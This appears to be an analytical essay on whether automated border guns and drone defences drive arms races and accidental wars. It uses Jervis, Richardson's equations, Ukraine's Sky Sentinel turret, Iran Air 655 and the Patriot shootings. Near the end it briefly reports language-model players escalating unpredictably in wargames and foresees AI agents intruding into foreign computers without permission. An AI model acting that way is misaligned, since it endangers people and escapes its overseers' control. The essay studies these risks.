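With no treaty in force, a government that wants to automate its border guns mainly has to consider how its neighbours will react. A neighbour may well ignore a machine gun with a range of 800 metres. But it may instead buy weapons that can get past the gun, and the first government may then look for a better one. The escalation claim is true only if exchanges like this happen often and grow over time.

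### Jervis's four cases

The usual explanation for such exchanges is the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is between states depends on whether defence or attack has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

One of his measures of advantage is money. If a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, attack has the advantage. If less than a dollar is enough, both states can afford to be safe at the same time. It also helps if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A government that only wants to be safe can then show this by buying only defensive weapons, and its neighbours get some warning if it starts to buy weapons for attack.

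| | Defensive weapons look different from offensive ones | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Very stable (a fixed border gun) | A security dilemma, but states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but an aggressor may win | Most dangerous (a mobile swarm) |

A fixed gun fits the most stable case because it cannot advance, and observers can see this from a distance. Inspectors can't see whether the gun is set to fire automatically, but that hardly matters here because a gun that fires without human approval still can't take territory.

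A sentry gun is less clearly defensive when it supports an advancing army. Jervis pointed out that anti-aircraft weapons look purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Automated guns that protect advancing troops from drones would support an attack in the same way today.

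A mobile swarm fits the most dangerous case. The same drones can stop an invading column of tanks or destroy aircraft on the other side's runways, and a neighbour can't know which use their owner intends. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms are hard to stop because they attack from many directions at once. The size of the attacker's advantage depends on what the defender has bought in the meantime, so a swarm's place in the table could change.

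### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to studying the causes of war, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* stand for the arms of two countries, measured for example by annual spending:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms grow. In the equation for *x*, *k* is how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, *a* is how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is its standing grievance or ambition, which would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the same quantities for the rival. If restraint outweighs reaction, so that *ab* is greater than *kl*, both countries settle at a steady level of arms. If *kl* is greater and both have grievances, their arms keep growing.

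If the two countries are identical, with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, their arms stop growing when 0.5*x* = *kx* + 1, or *x* = 1/(0.5 − *k*). Each country ends up with 10 units of arms if *k* = 0.4, and about 3.3 if *k* = 0.2. If *k* = 0.6, their arms never stop growing, because each unit leads the rival to add more arms than its cost leads the owner to cut.

Nobody has measured *k* for border guns, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the level of arms in the model depends heavily on *k*. Doubling the reaction from 0.2 to 0.4 triples the arms on both sides. One nervous country may not be enough to start a race. If *k* is 0.6 and *l* is 0.2, then *kl* is 0.12, which is below the 0.25 of *ab*, and the two countries settle at about 8.5 and 5.4 units.

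The dispute is over whether defensive guns raise or lower *k*, which measures how strongly a neighbour arms in response to a country's weapons. They should lower *k* if the neighbour only wants to be safe, because money spent on fixed guns can't be spent on weapons that could invade it. They may raise *k* if the neighbour wants to attack, or to have influence by threatening to, because it then needs more or better weapons to get past the guns. Richardson's *x* counts guns and bombers together, so predicting which will happen requires evidence from outside the equations about how neighbours have responded to such guns.

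### The Sky Sentinel turret

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have been adapting to each other's drones and defences month by month. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret carries a heavy machine gun, usually a 12.7-millimetre Browning M2, and can rotate 360 degrees. Radar supplies the drone's rough position, a camera picks it out, a laser rangefinder measures the distance, and software calculates how far ahead to aim, allowing for wind. Kabachynskyi reports in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?* that slack in the mechanism was one of the hardest problems, because a shift of one millimetre can make the bullets miss by tens of metres.

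Each turret costs about $150,000, and its developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 of them. Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, said the turret has a range of about one kilometre and works only in favourable conditions, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. Other outlets, including the Russian site Lenta.ru in *Киев установил Sky Sentinel против «Гераней»* (2026), give 1,500 metres, but that is probably the gun's maximum range, and Ihnat's figure is the better guide to its performance in service. A gun with a range of one kilometre covers at most about three square kilometres, and Kyiv has an area of more than 800. Even 30 turrets would cover little more than a tenth of the city, so they can protect power stations and bridges but not Kyiv as a whole.

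Deployment has been gradual. By May 2025 one prototype had shot down four Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. In August 2026 a machine-gun battalion in the Sumy region received five turrets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *В Киеве работает более 12 турелей Sky Sentinel*. A soldier there told the Ukrainian site LB.ua that the turret calculates its aim in a fraction of a second, to within a metre. On 4 October President Zelensky announced that the army had installed about a dozen in Kyiv, and he planned eight more for the surrounding region. The next day Ihnat said that the turrets had shot down their first jet-powered drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. On 26 October an air-defence brigade published footage of a turret on the back of a military vehicle with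 an operator's station inside, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. This mounting lets a crew move the gun to wherever drones are coming through.

No independent count of the turrets' successes has appeared. The manufacturer, Carmine Sky, claims that they are 85 per cent effective, according to Unmanned Airspace's *C-UAS-as-a-service*. Kabachynskyi was not a neutral observer, because he wrote for an outlet linked to UNITED24, the state fundraising platform that collected about $3.3 million for 22 turrets. Russian state television is not neutral either. Vesti.ru's *Украинская умная турель не справилась с российской ракетой* describes a video from November 2026 in which a turret fires continuously at a small cruise missile and misses. One miss, chosen by the other side, is weak evidence of how often the turret hits, but it is believable because the missile flies at about 800 km/h.

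Faster drones give a turret less time to shoot. An older Shahed flying at 200 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover the last kilometre to the turret. At 300 km/h a drone takes 12 seconds, and at 800 km/h it takes only 4.5, more than one of which passes before the first bullets reach it. If, for illustration, a turret needed four seconds to destroy each drone, it could stop four that arrived together at 200 km/h but only one at 800 km/h. An attacker can therefore beat the turret by sending more drones or faster ones. Flying high also works, since some jet-powered drones can fly at 5,000 metres or more, far above anything a machine gun can hit. The turret can then hit a drone only when it dives at something nearby.

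### Whether a person approves each shot

Reports conflict on how much the turret does by itself. Kabachynskyi wrote in 2025 that it detects, tracks and fires "on its own". In Focus.ua's *ЗСУ застосує першу автономну турель Sky Sentinel для знищення дронів Shahed*, Viktor Taran, who works at a training centre for drone operators, said that it needed no operator, but added that its results so far came from tests. An article on the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua says both that the turret shoots down drones "without any human intervention" and that it "requires human authorization before firing".

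Accounts of turrets in regular use are more consistent. Since January 2026 Carmine Sky has also sold protection to private companies, with civilian employees operating guns mounted on towers. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle visited this operation, and Charter97 (2026) and Hvylya's *Ukraine launches world's first private air defense* relayed its account. The turret finds and follows the drone, and an operator, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, confirms the order to fire. Vesti.ru describes the same division of labour, and Russian state media have no reason to make a Ukrainian weapon sound more restrained than it is. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, from October 2026, describes an operator who "simply monitors the system". That phrase refers to not having to keep the drone in the sights by hand, so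 it does not show that the gun fires without approval.

Sky Sentinel therefore most likely needs a human to authorise firing, and the claims of full autonomy seem to come from early publicity that did not distinguish aiming from firing. The evidence is stronger for the company's turrets than for the army's. A setting that skips approval may exist, as it does on the South Korean Super aEgis II, and crews will be more tempted to use it as drones get faster. They do not have to use it even with a window of 4.5 seconds, because radar can detect a drone well before it comes within range, and the operator can approve the engagement then.

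### Why Russia turned to jets

Russia began launching propeller-driven Shahed drones in the autumn of 2022 and later built its own version, the Geran. Launches peaked at nearly 7,500 in May 2026, by which time Ukraine was stopping up to 95 per cent of them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, then counted 1,500 jet-powered drones in July and 3,000 in August, according to The Irish Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026).

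Estimates of the new drones' speed vary. In NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies puts the Geran-5's speed at up to about 600 km/h. *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* (Moskalenko, 2026) gives a figure of more than 800 km/h. At either speed, the new drones outrun most of the defences that worked against the old ones.

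Ukrainian officials believe their success against Shahed drones drove Russia to build jet-powered ones, and drone crews told Moskalenko the same. Most of that success came from interceptor drones, small aircraft costing about $2,300 each that a pilot steers into a Shahed or blows up beside it. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) also presents the new Geran-4 as a way around low-cost interceptors. Guns contributed less. Bondar says mobile teams with heavy machine guns helped the interceptor drones close the gap between the cost of defence and the cost of attack, but those teams aimed by hand for most of the war.

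Sky Sentinel itself can't have been the cause. Ukrainian military intelligence first warned of the jets in September 2025, a few months after the turret's first combat tests, and Russia was launching thousands of them before the dozen turrets went up in Kyiv in response. The jets also had advantages unrelated to guns, since they carry heavier warheads, fly further and use up surface-to-air missiles that Ukraine is short of. This is all inference from timing and performance, because the accounts of Russia's motives come from Ukrainians and outside analysts, not from Russian planners.

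The Ukrainian case therefore supports a limited version of the escalation claim. A cheap defence that works gives an attacker a reason to move to faster weapons. Interceptor drones had this effect, and automated guns could too. However, the case is poor evidence for the security dilemma, because Russia was already attacking and bought jets to get its attacks through, not because Ukrainian defences made it feel unsafe. Its strong reaction in wartime is little guide to how a neighbour would react to a new gun in peacetime.

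### How autonomy spreads

Altmann and Sauer, who focus more on peacetime, argue that autonomous weapons will spread much more easily than nuclear weapons did. A nuclear programme needs uranium ore, centrifuges and special fuses, which other governments can watch for and refuse to sell. Autonomy needs only civilian electronics and software, which thousands of engineers in universities and private firms are improving for other purposes, so export controls would help in few places.

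The quality of the weapons would still differ. An army that wants its weapons to obey the laws of war and survive against a modern enemy has to test them at length, but a less scrupulous government or an armed group could make do with something crude. Altmann and Sauer expect any technical lead to be short, however, because hackers can steal software. They also describe how uncertainty speeds up an arms race, as each side watches the other's trials, guesses at what it has not seen, and hurries to avoid falling behind. Horowitz, a political scientist who has studied autonomous weapons and deterrence, likewise stresses how uncertain military AI is and how little outsiders can see of its programming.

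They connect this spread to defensive guns in one place. They write that military planners have singled out saturation attacks, which send more weapons than a defence can handle at once, as a way to defeat present and future defences. Researchers are studying swarms partly as a way to overwhelm automatic defences, much as missiles with several warheads could overwhelm missile defences in the Cold War. In this case a defensive gun would encourage a mobile attack weapon, but crewed guns, missiles and jammers give an attacker the same reason to build a swarm.

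Governments have been competing over such weapons in 2025 and 2026. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an essay from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, treats the US military's Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in April, as a sign that these weapons have become a permanent part of war. The command shows that the Pentagon expects to use autonomous weapons in large numbers, but not how many it is buying or whether a rival's purchases prompted the decision.

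Smaller wars may speed up the competition by showing which weapons work. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge this likely in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, though they apply "likely" only to the direction of the effect, not to its size. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. They also think the danger of a war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, the distinction Jervis draws.

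Many of the automated weapons that have spread so far are defensive. Russia has an anti-drone turret, the Kalitka, and Lenta.ru reported in June 2026 that one had used 37 rounds to destroy a Ukrainian drone. A U.S. Army (2026) paper on Sky Sentinel recommends buying similar cheap automated guns. More than ten Ukrainian units use a different, compact turret whose operator approves each engagement with one button (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*). When Iranian drones got through American air defences in the Persian Gulf, Ukrainian interceptor drones and specialists came to help protect U.S. bases. States that copy one another's anti-drone guns are competing, but this may make all of them harder to attack.

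### Race or modernisation

Whether this is an arms race depends on how the term is defined. Armies routinely replace old equipment, and two armies that buy similar things in the same decade may be responding to the same new technology rather than to each other. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, made this argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He noted that scholars usually reserve "arms race" for rivals who expand their forces or budgets unusually fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. He argued that military AI did not meet that standard because it took up only a small part of defence spending. Horowitz had argued in 2018 that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine, which armies adopted for many purposes.

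Scharre was right that "arms race" was the wrong term, and the figures that could prove him wrong today, such as each country's yearly spending on autonomous weapons, are mostly secret or mixed up with other budgets. He still worried that competition would push armies to speed up battle beyond human control and skimp on safety tests to field systems sooner. Neither danger requires unusually fast growth in spending. A state could cut short the testing of an automatic gun because a neighbour had just bought one, even if both defence budgets were shrinking.

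The war in Ukraine meets one part of the stricter definition, because many of each side's steps are clearly responses to the other's. But it differs from the naval race before 1914, which began before the war did.

### Whether cheap defence wins

Another reply is that rivals do respond, but the defender still comes out ahead. Before Russia used jet-powered drones, Jervis's money test clearly favoured Ukraine. The Irish Times puts the price of a propeller-driven drone at €17,000 to €43,000, many times that of the interceptor drone that brought it down. Jet-powered drones cost $100,000 to $200,000 each, according to Ukrainian experts cited by UNITED24 Media, so Russia had to pay several times as much per drone to keep getting through.

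We can estimate what Russia gained from the share of drones that Ukraine stops. If the defence stops 95 per cent, an attacker has to launch 20 drones for each one that gets through (1 ÷ 0.05). The October figures come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The figures for late November, when Ukraine destroyed 871 of 1,126 jets in a week, come from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

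| Drone and period | Share stopped | Launches for each one that gets through | Cost of those launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller, at Ukraine's peak | 95% | 20 | €340,000–860,000 |
| Propeller, October 2026 | 89% | 9 | €150,000–390,000 |
| Jet, October 2026 | 66% | 3 | $290,000–590,000 |
| Jet, 22–28 November 2026 | 77% | 4 to 5 | $440,000–880,000 |

On these numbers, the jets were a reasonable buy in October compared with propeller drones when Ukraine's defences against them were at their peak. By late November the jets had lost most of that advantage, and the propeller drones were doing better again, perhaps because the defenders were busy with the jets. These estimates are rough, since the shares come from Ukraine's General Staff and cover every kind of defence, not only turrets, and a drone that gets through may still hit nothing. Prices are also disputed. Kabachynskyi put a propeller-driven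 Shahed at about $100,000, and at that price the jets look like a bargain throughout.

The table also omits Ukraine's costs. Ihnat said that fighter aircraft, especially F-16s, are the main defence against jets, and that pilots short of missiles have to close in and use their cannon, at some risk from debris. A reusable $150,000 turret would be much cheaper, but its range is so short that it can mostly fire only at jets attacking something nearby. Cheap automated guns can therefore give defenders the advantage around a bridge or a power station but do little to protect the country as a whole. An attacker may respond by aiming somewhere else, which requires no new weapon and so does not lead to an arms race.

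### Arms races and war

The last step in the argument is from arms races to war. *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, a 2015 Defense One essay by one of the drafters of that year's open letter, states flatly that arms races make disputes between rivals more likely to occur and to escalate. It gives no data, but political scientists have been counting cases for decades.

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 per cent) ended in war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, only three (4 per cent) did. Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in a world war as a separate case, so a few large wars accounted for most of the 23. They also found that his index of arms races could give a high score when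 only one of the two countries was arming quickly.

Paul Diehl corrected for both in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), and most of the effect disappeared. Only three of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and ten of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them. Later studies got results between the two. Susan Sample found in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) that build-ups made escalation more likely, but the link was much weaker after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave governments a strong reason to stop short of war. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) that, among long-standing rivals, those in an arms race were more likely to have military disputes and wars.

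It remains uncertain whether arms build-ups cause wars. Governments arm when they expect a war, so a build-up may come before the fighting without causing it. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes just part of this problem, because a rivalry can get worse for reasons that also lead both sides to arm.

These studies also measure military spending or the size of armed forces, as Richardson's *x* does, without accounting for which weapons the money is spent on. Two neighbours that each raised spending on fixed border guns by 10 per cent a year would count as racing just as much as two that did the same with bombers, although by Jervis's argument the neighbours with the guns should be getting safer.

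## Fast clashes between automatic weapons

Neighbours that have stopped adding to their arsenals could still start fighting by accident if their weapons react to each other faster than people can step in. Writers on military AI call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped cause a sharp fall in American share prices within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that analysts expect from military AI, and links them to the speed of autonomous weapons.

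### The feared sequence

Altmann and Sauer describe how two swarms facing each other at close range during a political crisis could start fighting by accident. One side's weapon mistakes a false signal, perhaps a sudden movement on the other side or a malfunction, for an attack and fires. The other side's weapon detects real shots and correctly returns fire. Nearby units join in. Senior officers learn of the exchange after people have died, and each government has to decide whether to believe the other's claim that it was an accident. Rehearsals can't rule this out, because an army can't test how its own software will interact with an enemy's.

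Whether a false shot starts a longer exchange of fire depends on how many further shots each shot provokes. If each provokes *m* more on average, one false shot leads to an average total of 1 + *m* + *m*² + … shots, which equals 1/(1 − *m*) when *m* is below one. The average incident therefore involves 1.25 shots if *m* is 0.2 and ten if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is above one, the exchange can keep growing until the ammunition runs out or somebody intervenes.

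Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example of such growth. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for an out-of-print biology textbook. One program priced its copy just below the rival's, and the other priced its copy about 27 per cent above, so each round of adjustments multiplied both prices by about 1.27. Within weeks the book cost $23.7 million. Both programs followed their owners' instructions. One seller eventually noticed and stepped in before anyone had bought the book.

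### How far border guns fit

The value of *m* can come close to one only if both sides have weapons that fire without approval, the weapons are within range of each other, and they are set to return fire. Fixed guns seldom meet all three conditions.

| Setting | Both sides automated | Within reach of each other | Set to answer fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza fence (Sentry Tech) | No | No opposing gun | No; a soldier decides |
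| Korean border (SGR-A1) | Only the South is known to have such guns | At very few posts | No; the software looks for people |
| Two warships with Phalanx | Yes | Rarely | Only against incoming missiles and aircraft |
| Two swarms in a crisis | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Even within range, the Korean gun would not react to a bullet or recognise an enemy gun as a target. A border gun could return fire only if its owner added sensors that locate the source of a shot. Phalanx guns don't shoot at each other either. When the Jarrett's Phalanx hit the Missouri in 1991, the battleship did not fire back.

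Border guns could more realistically start a slower exchange, in which a gun shoots someone by mistake and the people on the other side decide how to respond. Something close to this happened in Korea on 3 May 2020, when four heavy machine-gun rounds from a North Korean guard post hit a South Korean one. The South took 32 minutes to fire the first of two volleys in reply, partly because its remote-controlled machine gun had broken down. The fighting stopped there. The United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice, found that both sides had violated the armistice and could not determine whether the North had fired on purpose. An automatic gun set to return fire would have fired back within seconds, before anyone had considered whether the shots were a mistake.

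### A thousand guard posts

Even very reliable guns will make mistakes if there are enough of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 guns that fire by themselves, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false engagement on any given day. Over a year (1,000 × 365 = 365,000 gun-days), the chance of at least one false engagement is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^365,000, or about 31 per cent. If a person checks every engagement and stops 99 out of 100 false ones, the daily chance for each gun falls to one in 100 million, and the yearly chance for all the guns falls to about 0.4 per cent.

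The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, and an army would struggle to measure the real rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it is no higher than one in a million, the army would need about three million gun-days without a false engagement, or more than eight years of service for all 1,000 guns. A major software update could make much of that record irrelevant.

The calculation also assumes that the posts fail independently, which is doubtful. They run the same software, receive the same updates and often share the same fog or low sun. At the extreme, if all 1,000 guns fail together or not at all, the chance of a failure in a given year drops to about one in 2,700, but all 1,000 would then open fire on the same day. A neighbour might accept that a single burst from one post was an accident, but would probably mistake simultaneous fire along the whole border for an invasion. Shared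 faults therefore make false engagements rarer but much more dangerous, so the 31 per cent figure is a poor guide to the risk of war.

It is just as doubtful that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. The operator usually sees the same camera picture that misled the software, with a box already marking the object as a target. If the operator stops only 90 out of 100 false engagements, the yearly chance is 3.6 per cent, and if the operator stops half, it is 17 per cent. The protection human authorisation gives depends almost entirely on the share of false engagements the operator stops, which can fall sharply when the operator is frightened or expects an attack.

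### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once and has a setting in which it fires by itself, though that setting played no part in the shooting. The captain, Will Rogers, was already fighting Iranian gunboats when his crew told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. He had nearly four minutes to decide, and he authorised two missiles.

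The American military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the flight as climbing and sending a civilian code. But crewmen reported that it was descending and speeding up. One of them had left his equipment set to the distance of the airport, so he also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. Fogarty concluded that stress had led the men to fit what they saw to the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

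The system's design made the error easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so the men had to read it from a small display and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. Some later analysts point out that the software had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending. The captain may have asked about the airliner and been told about the other aircraft.

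The case is poor evidence that automatic weapons start wars, since people made the decision and had time to make it. It gives more reason to doubt that a human check stops 99 errors in 100. It also shows that a terrible mistake doesn't always lead to escalation. Many Iranians believed that the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately, but Iran did not retaliate against the US Navy, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted by then, and a stronger country might have responded differently.

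### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, with or without a person's approval for each shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units killed three allied airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

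On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The radars had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case the threat was real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In between, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought an enemy was about to shoot and fired a missile that hit the radar, but nobody was hurt. This resembles the start of the feared sequence, in which a false signal prompts an armed response, although here a person fired the missile. The exchange stopped there because the pilot and the Patriot crew were on the same side and someone could tell them so.

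A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The army had designed these procedures for heavy missile attacks, when most fast objects are missiles. In Iraq the allies flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy launched only a handful of missiles, so almost everything in the sky was friendly and the procedures put returning aircraft in danger.

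None of the inquiries divided the blame into percentages. Their findings suggest roughly the following:

| Case | Deaths | Machines | People | People trusting machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 290 | Small part; correct data, badly displayed | Largest part; the crew misread the flight under stress | Little; the crew contradicted the system's data |
| Tornado | 2 | Large part; wrong classification and failed identification equipment | Some; narrow training | Large part; the crew accepted the classification |
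| F/A-18 | 1 | Large part; a false missile track | Large part; an order given without regard to the automatic setting | Some; the officer took the false track seriously |

A sentry gun at a closed border has fewer chances to shoot friendly people than Patriot had, because few of them walk in front of it. It would lose that advantage in a crisis that sent refugees or the country's own patrols into the border zone.

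### The comparison with the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to the two American regulators who investigated, a large investor had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The Chicago exchange's computers then halted trading in these contracts for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to come in, and the price began to recover.

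The crash shows that programs written by competing owners can produce a result that none of them wanted, faster than people can follow. It supports one step in the feared sequence, in which an automatic shot triggers an automatic reply. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Trading programs routinely interact thousands of times a second, whereas two guns interact only if one fires, and they can run out of ammunition.

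The military case looks worse than the financial one. The exchanges could halt trading, and they later cancelled the most absurd trades. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists over two hostile states, and deaths cannot be reversed.

But a government can put a circuit breaker in its own weapons without an authority above it. It could program a gun to fire one short burst and then wait for a person to decide whether to continue. If each shot by country A provokes *p* shots from country B, and each of those provokes *q* shots from A, a full round multiplies the fire by *p* × *q*. If *p* and *q* are both 2, the fire quadruples every round. If A cuts its *q* to 0.2, the product is 0.4 and the exchange dies out, even though B has changed nothing. A would run some risk of losing guns to a real attack, but that is easier to accept for a machine that costs about $330,000 than for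 a crewed ship.

### War games and newer experiments

No two automated forces have yet met in a crisis, so some researchers have used wargames instead. For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues ran one set in a future conflict in East Asia. The players commanded crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces and could choose how much their systems did by themselves. They used these settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

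RAND calls the work exploratory, and a wargame can't show how likely such escalation is. A game's organisers must decide how machines would react, so the result depends partly on their assumptions. Players who know that nobody will die may also take more risks than real leaders. The finding about signals is perhaps the most useful one for sentry guns. A government that wants to look determined has a reason to announce that it has switched its border guns to automatic. Its neighbour can't check the claim but may prepare as if it were true.

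In a 2019 article, Horowitz analysed the same danger by separating the greater speed of autonomous weapons from the reduced human control over what happens in battle. The two often occur together but don't have to, since Phalanx is fast but can be switched off by its crew, and a loitering munition may be slow but impossible to recall. Loss of control matters for any weapon that fires at the wrong target. Speed matters most in crises where both sides fear losing within minutes, which is not the situation of a country with machine guns on its border.

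A more recent tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, involved drones and uncrewed vessels near China. According to Breaking Defense, the participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these machines even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. They thought this was the best way to reduce accidents and escalation driven by algorithms. Their conclusion is consistent with the circuit breaker calculation, in which restraint by one side can be enough.

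Other experiments have AI systems play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight imaginary countries, and all five showed some escalation that was hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They state in the full title that they don't know the answer. These games test machines that advise or replace a government, so they provide very little evidence about a gun whose software can only tell a person from a deer.

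### Holding fire

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines should make accidents less likely. A frightened sentry may shoot at a noise because he could die if he waits. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so its owner can program it to hold fire until there is a second sign of attack, or until the enemy shoots first. This is a good argument for guard guns, provided that no soldiers depend on them for protection. It doesn't work for Phalanx, because the ship will be lost if the gun holds fire until the missile is confirmed to be real. Altmann and Sauer fear a similar problem with swarms, because a side that holds back could lose its weapons before using them.

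Whether a gun delays firing also depends on its owner, who may be as frightened as any human sentry. A commander who expects an attack that night may shorten the delay on every gun at once, so one nervous decision affects the whole border.

Another reply is that armies dislike weapons they can't control, and so will keep people in charge without any treaty. The choices of the Super aEgis II's customers support this, but armies don't always act on that preference. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in training exercises before the war, and the army had still sent it to Iraq without a fix. Officers may also believe they control a weapon when they don't, as the officer who readied the launchers on 2 April evidently did.

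### Buffer zones, conduct rules and hotlines

Distance is the simplest safeguard against an exchange of fire between fixed guns. If both countries keep guns with a range of 800 metres at least a kilometre behind the border, neither gun can reach the other, whatever its software does. Each side can check this with a satellite photograph. In 2018 the two Koreas each agreed to withdraw 11 guard posts that stood within a kilometre of an opposing post. They also agreed that in incidents on the ground, each side would give two spoken warnings and then fire warning shots twice before any attack. An engineer could program a gun to follow this sequence. But North Korea began rebuilding posts in late 2023, and South Korea suspended the whole agreement in June 2024.

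Agreements on conduct can also remove false signs of an attack. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. A gun that automatically points at whatever enters its sector could break a rule like this many times a day. To comply, its owner would have to keep the barrel still while the cameras followed an object, which would delay firing by about a second.

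A hotline call is too slow to prevent an automatic reply, but it can stop the next unit from joining in or persuade a government that the first shot was a mistake. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and Altmann and Sauer count it among the things that gave people time to check false alarms in the Cold War. The glass box that Altmann and Sauer propose for checking a treaty could also help a caller be believed, because a government could hand over the record of the sensor data that made its gun fire.

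### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have begun to set up a hotline dedicated to AI. An earlier attempt failed in Switzerland in 2024, when the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments took up the idea again in May 2026, after the AI company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed them.

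After a September summit in Washington, China and the US announced that they would create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's foreign ministry said they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The AI channel was still unfinished in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

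Nobody has yet said publicly what would count as an incident under the planned US-China AI channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects the likely trigger to be an AI agent that gets into computers in the other country without permission. He told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The channel may not cover shots fired by automatic weapons.

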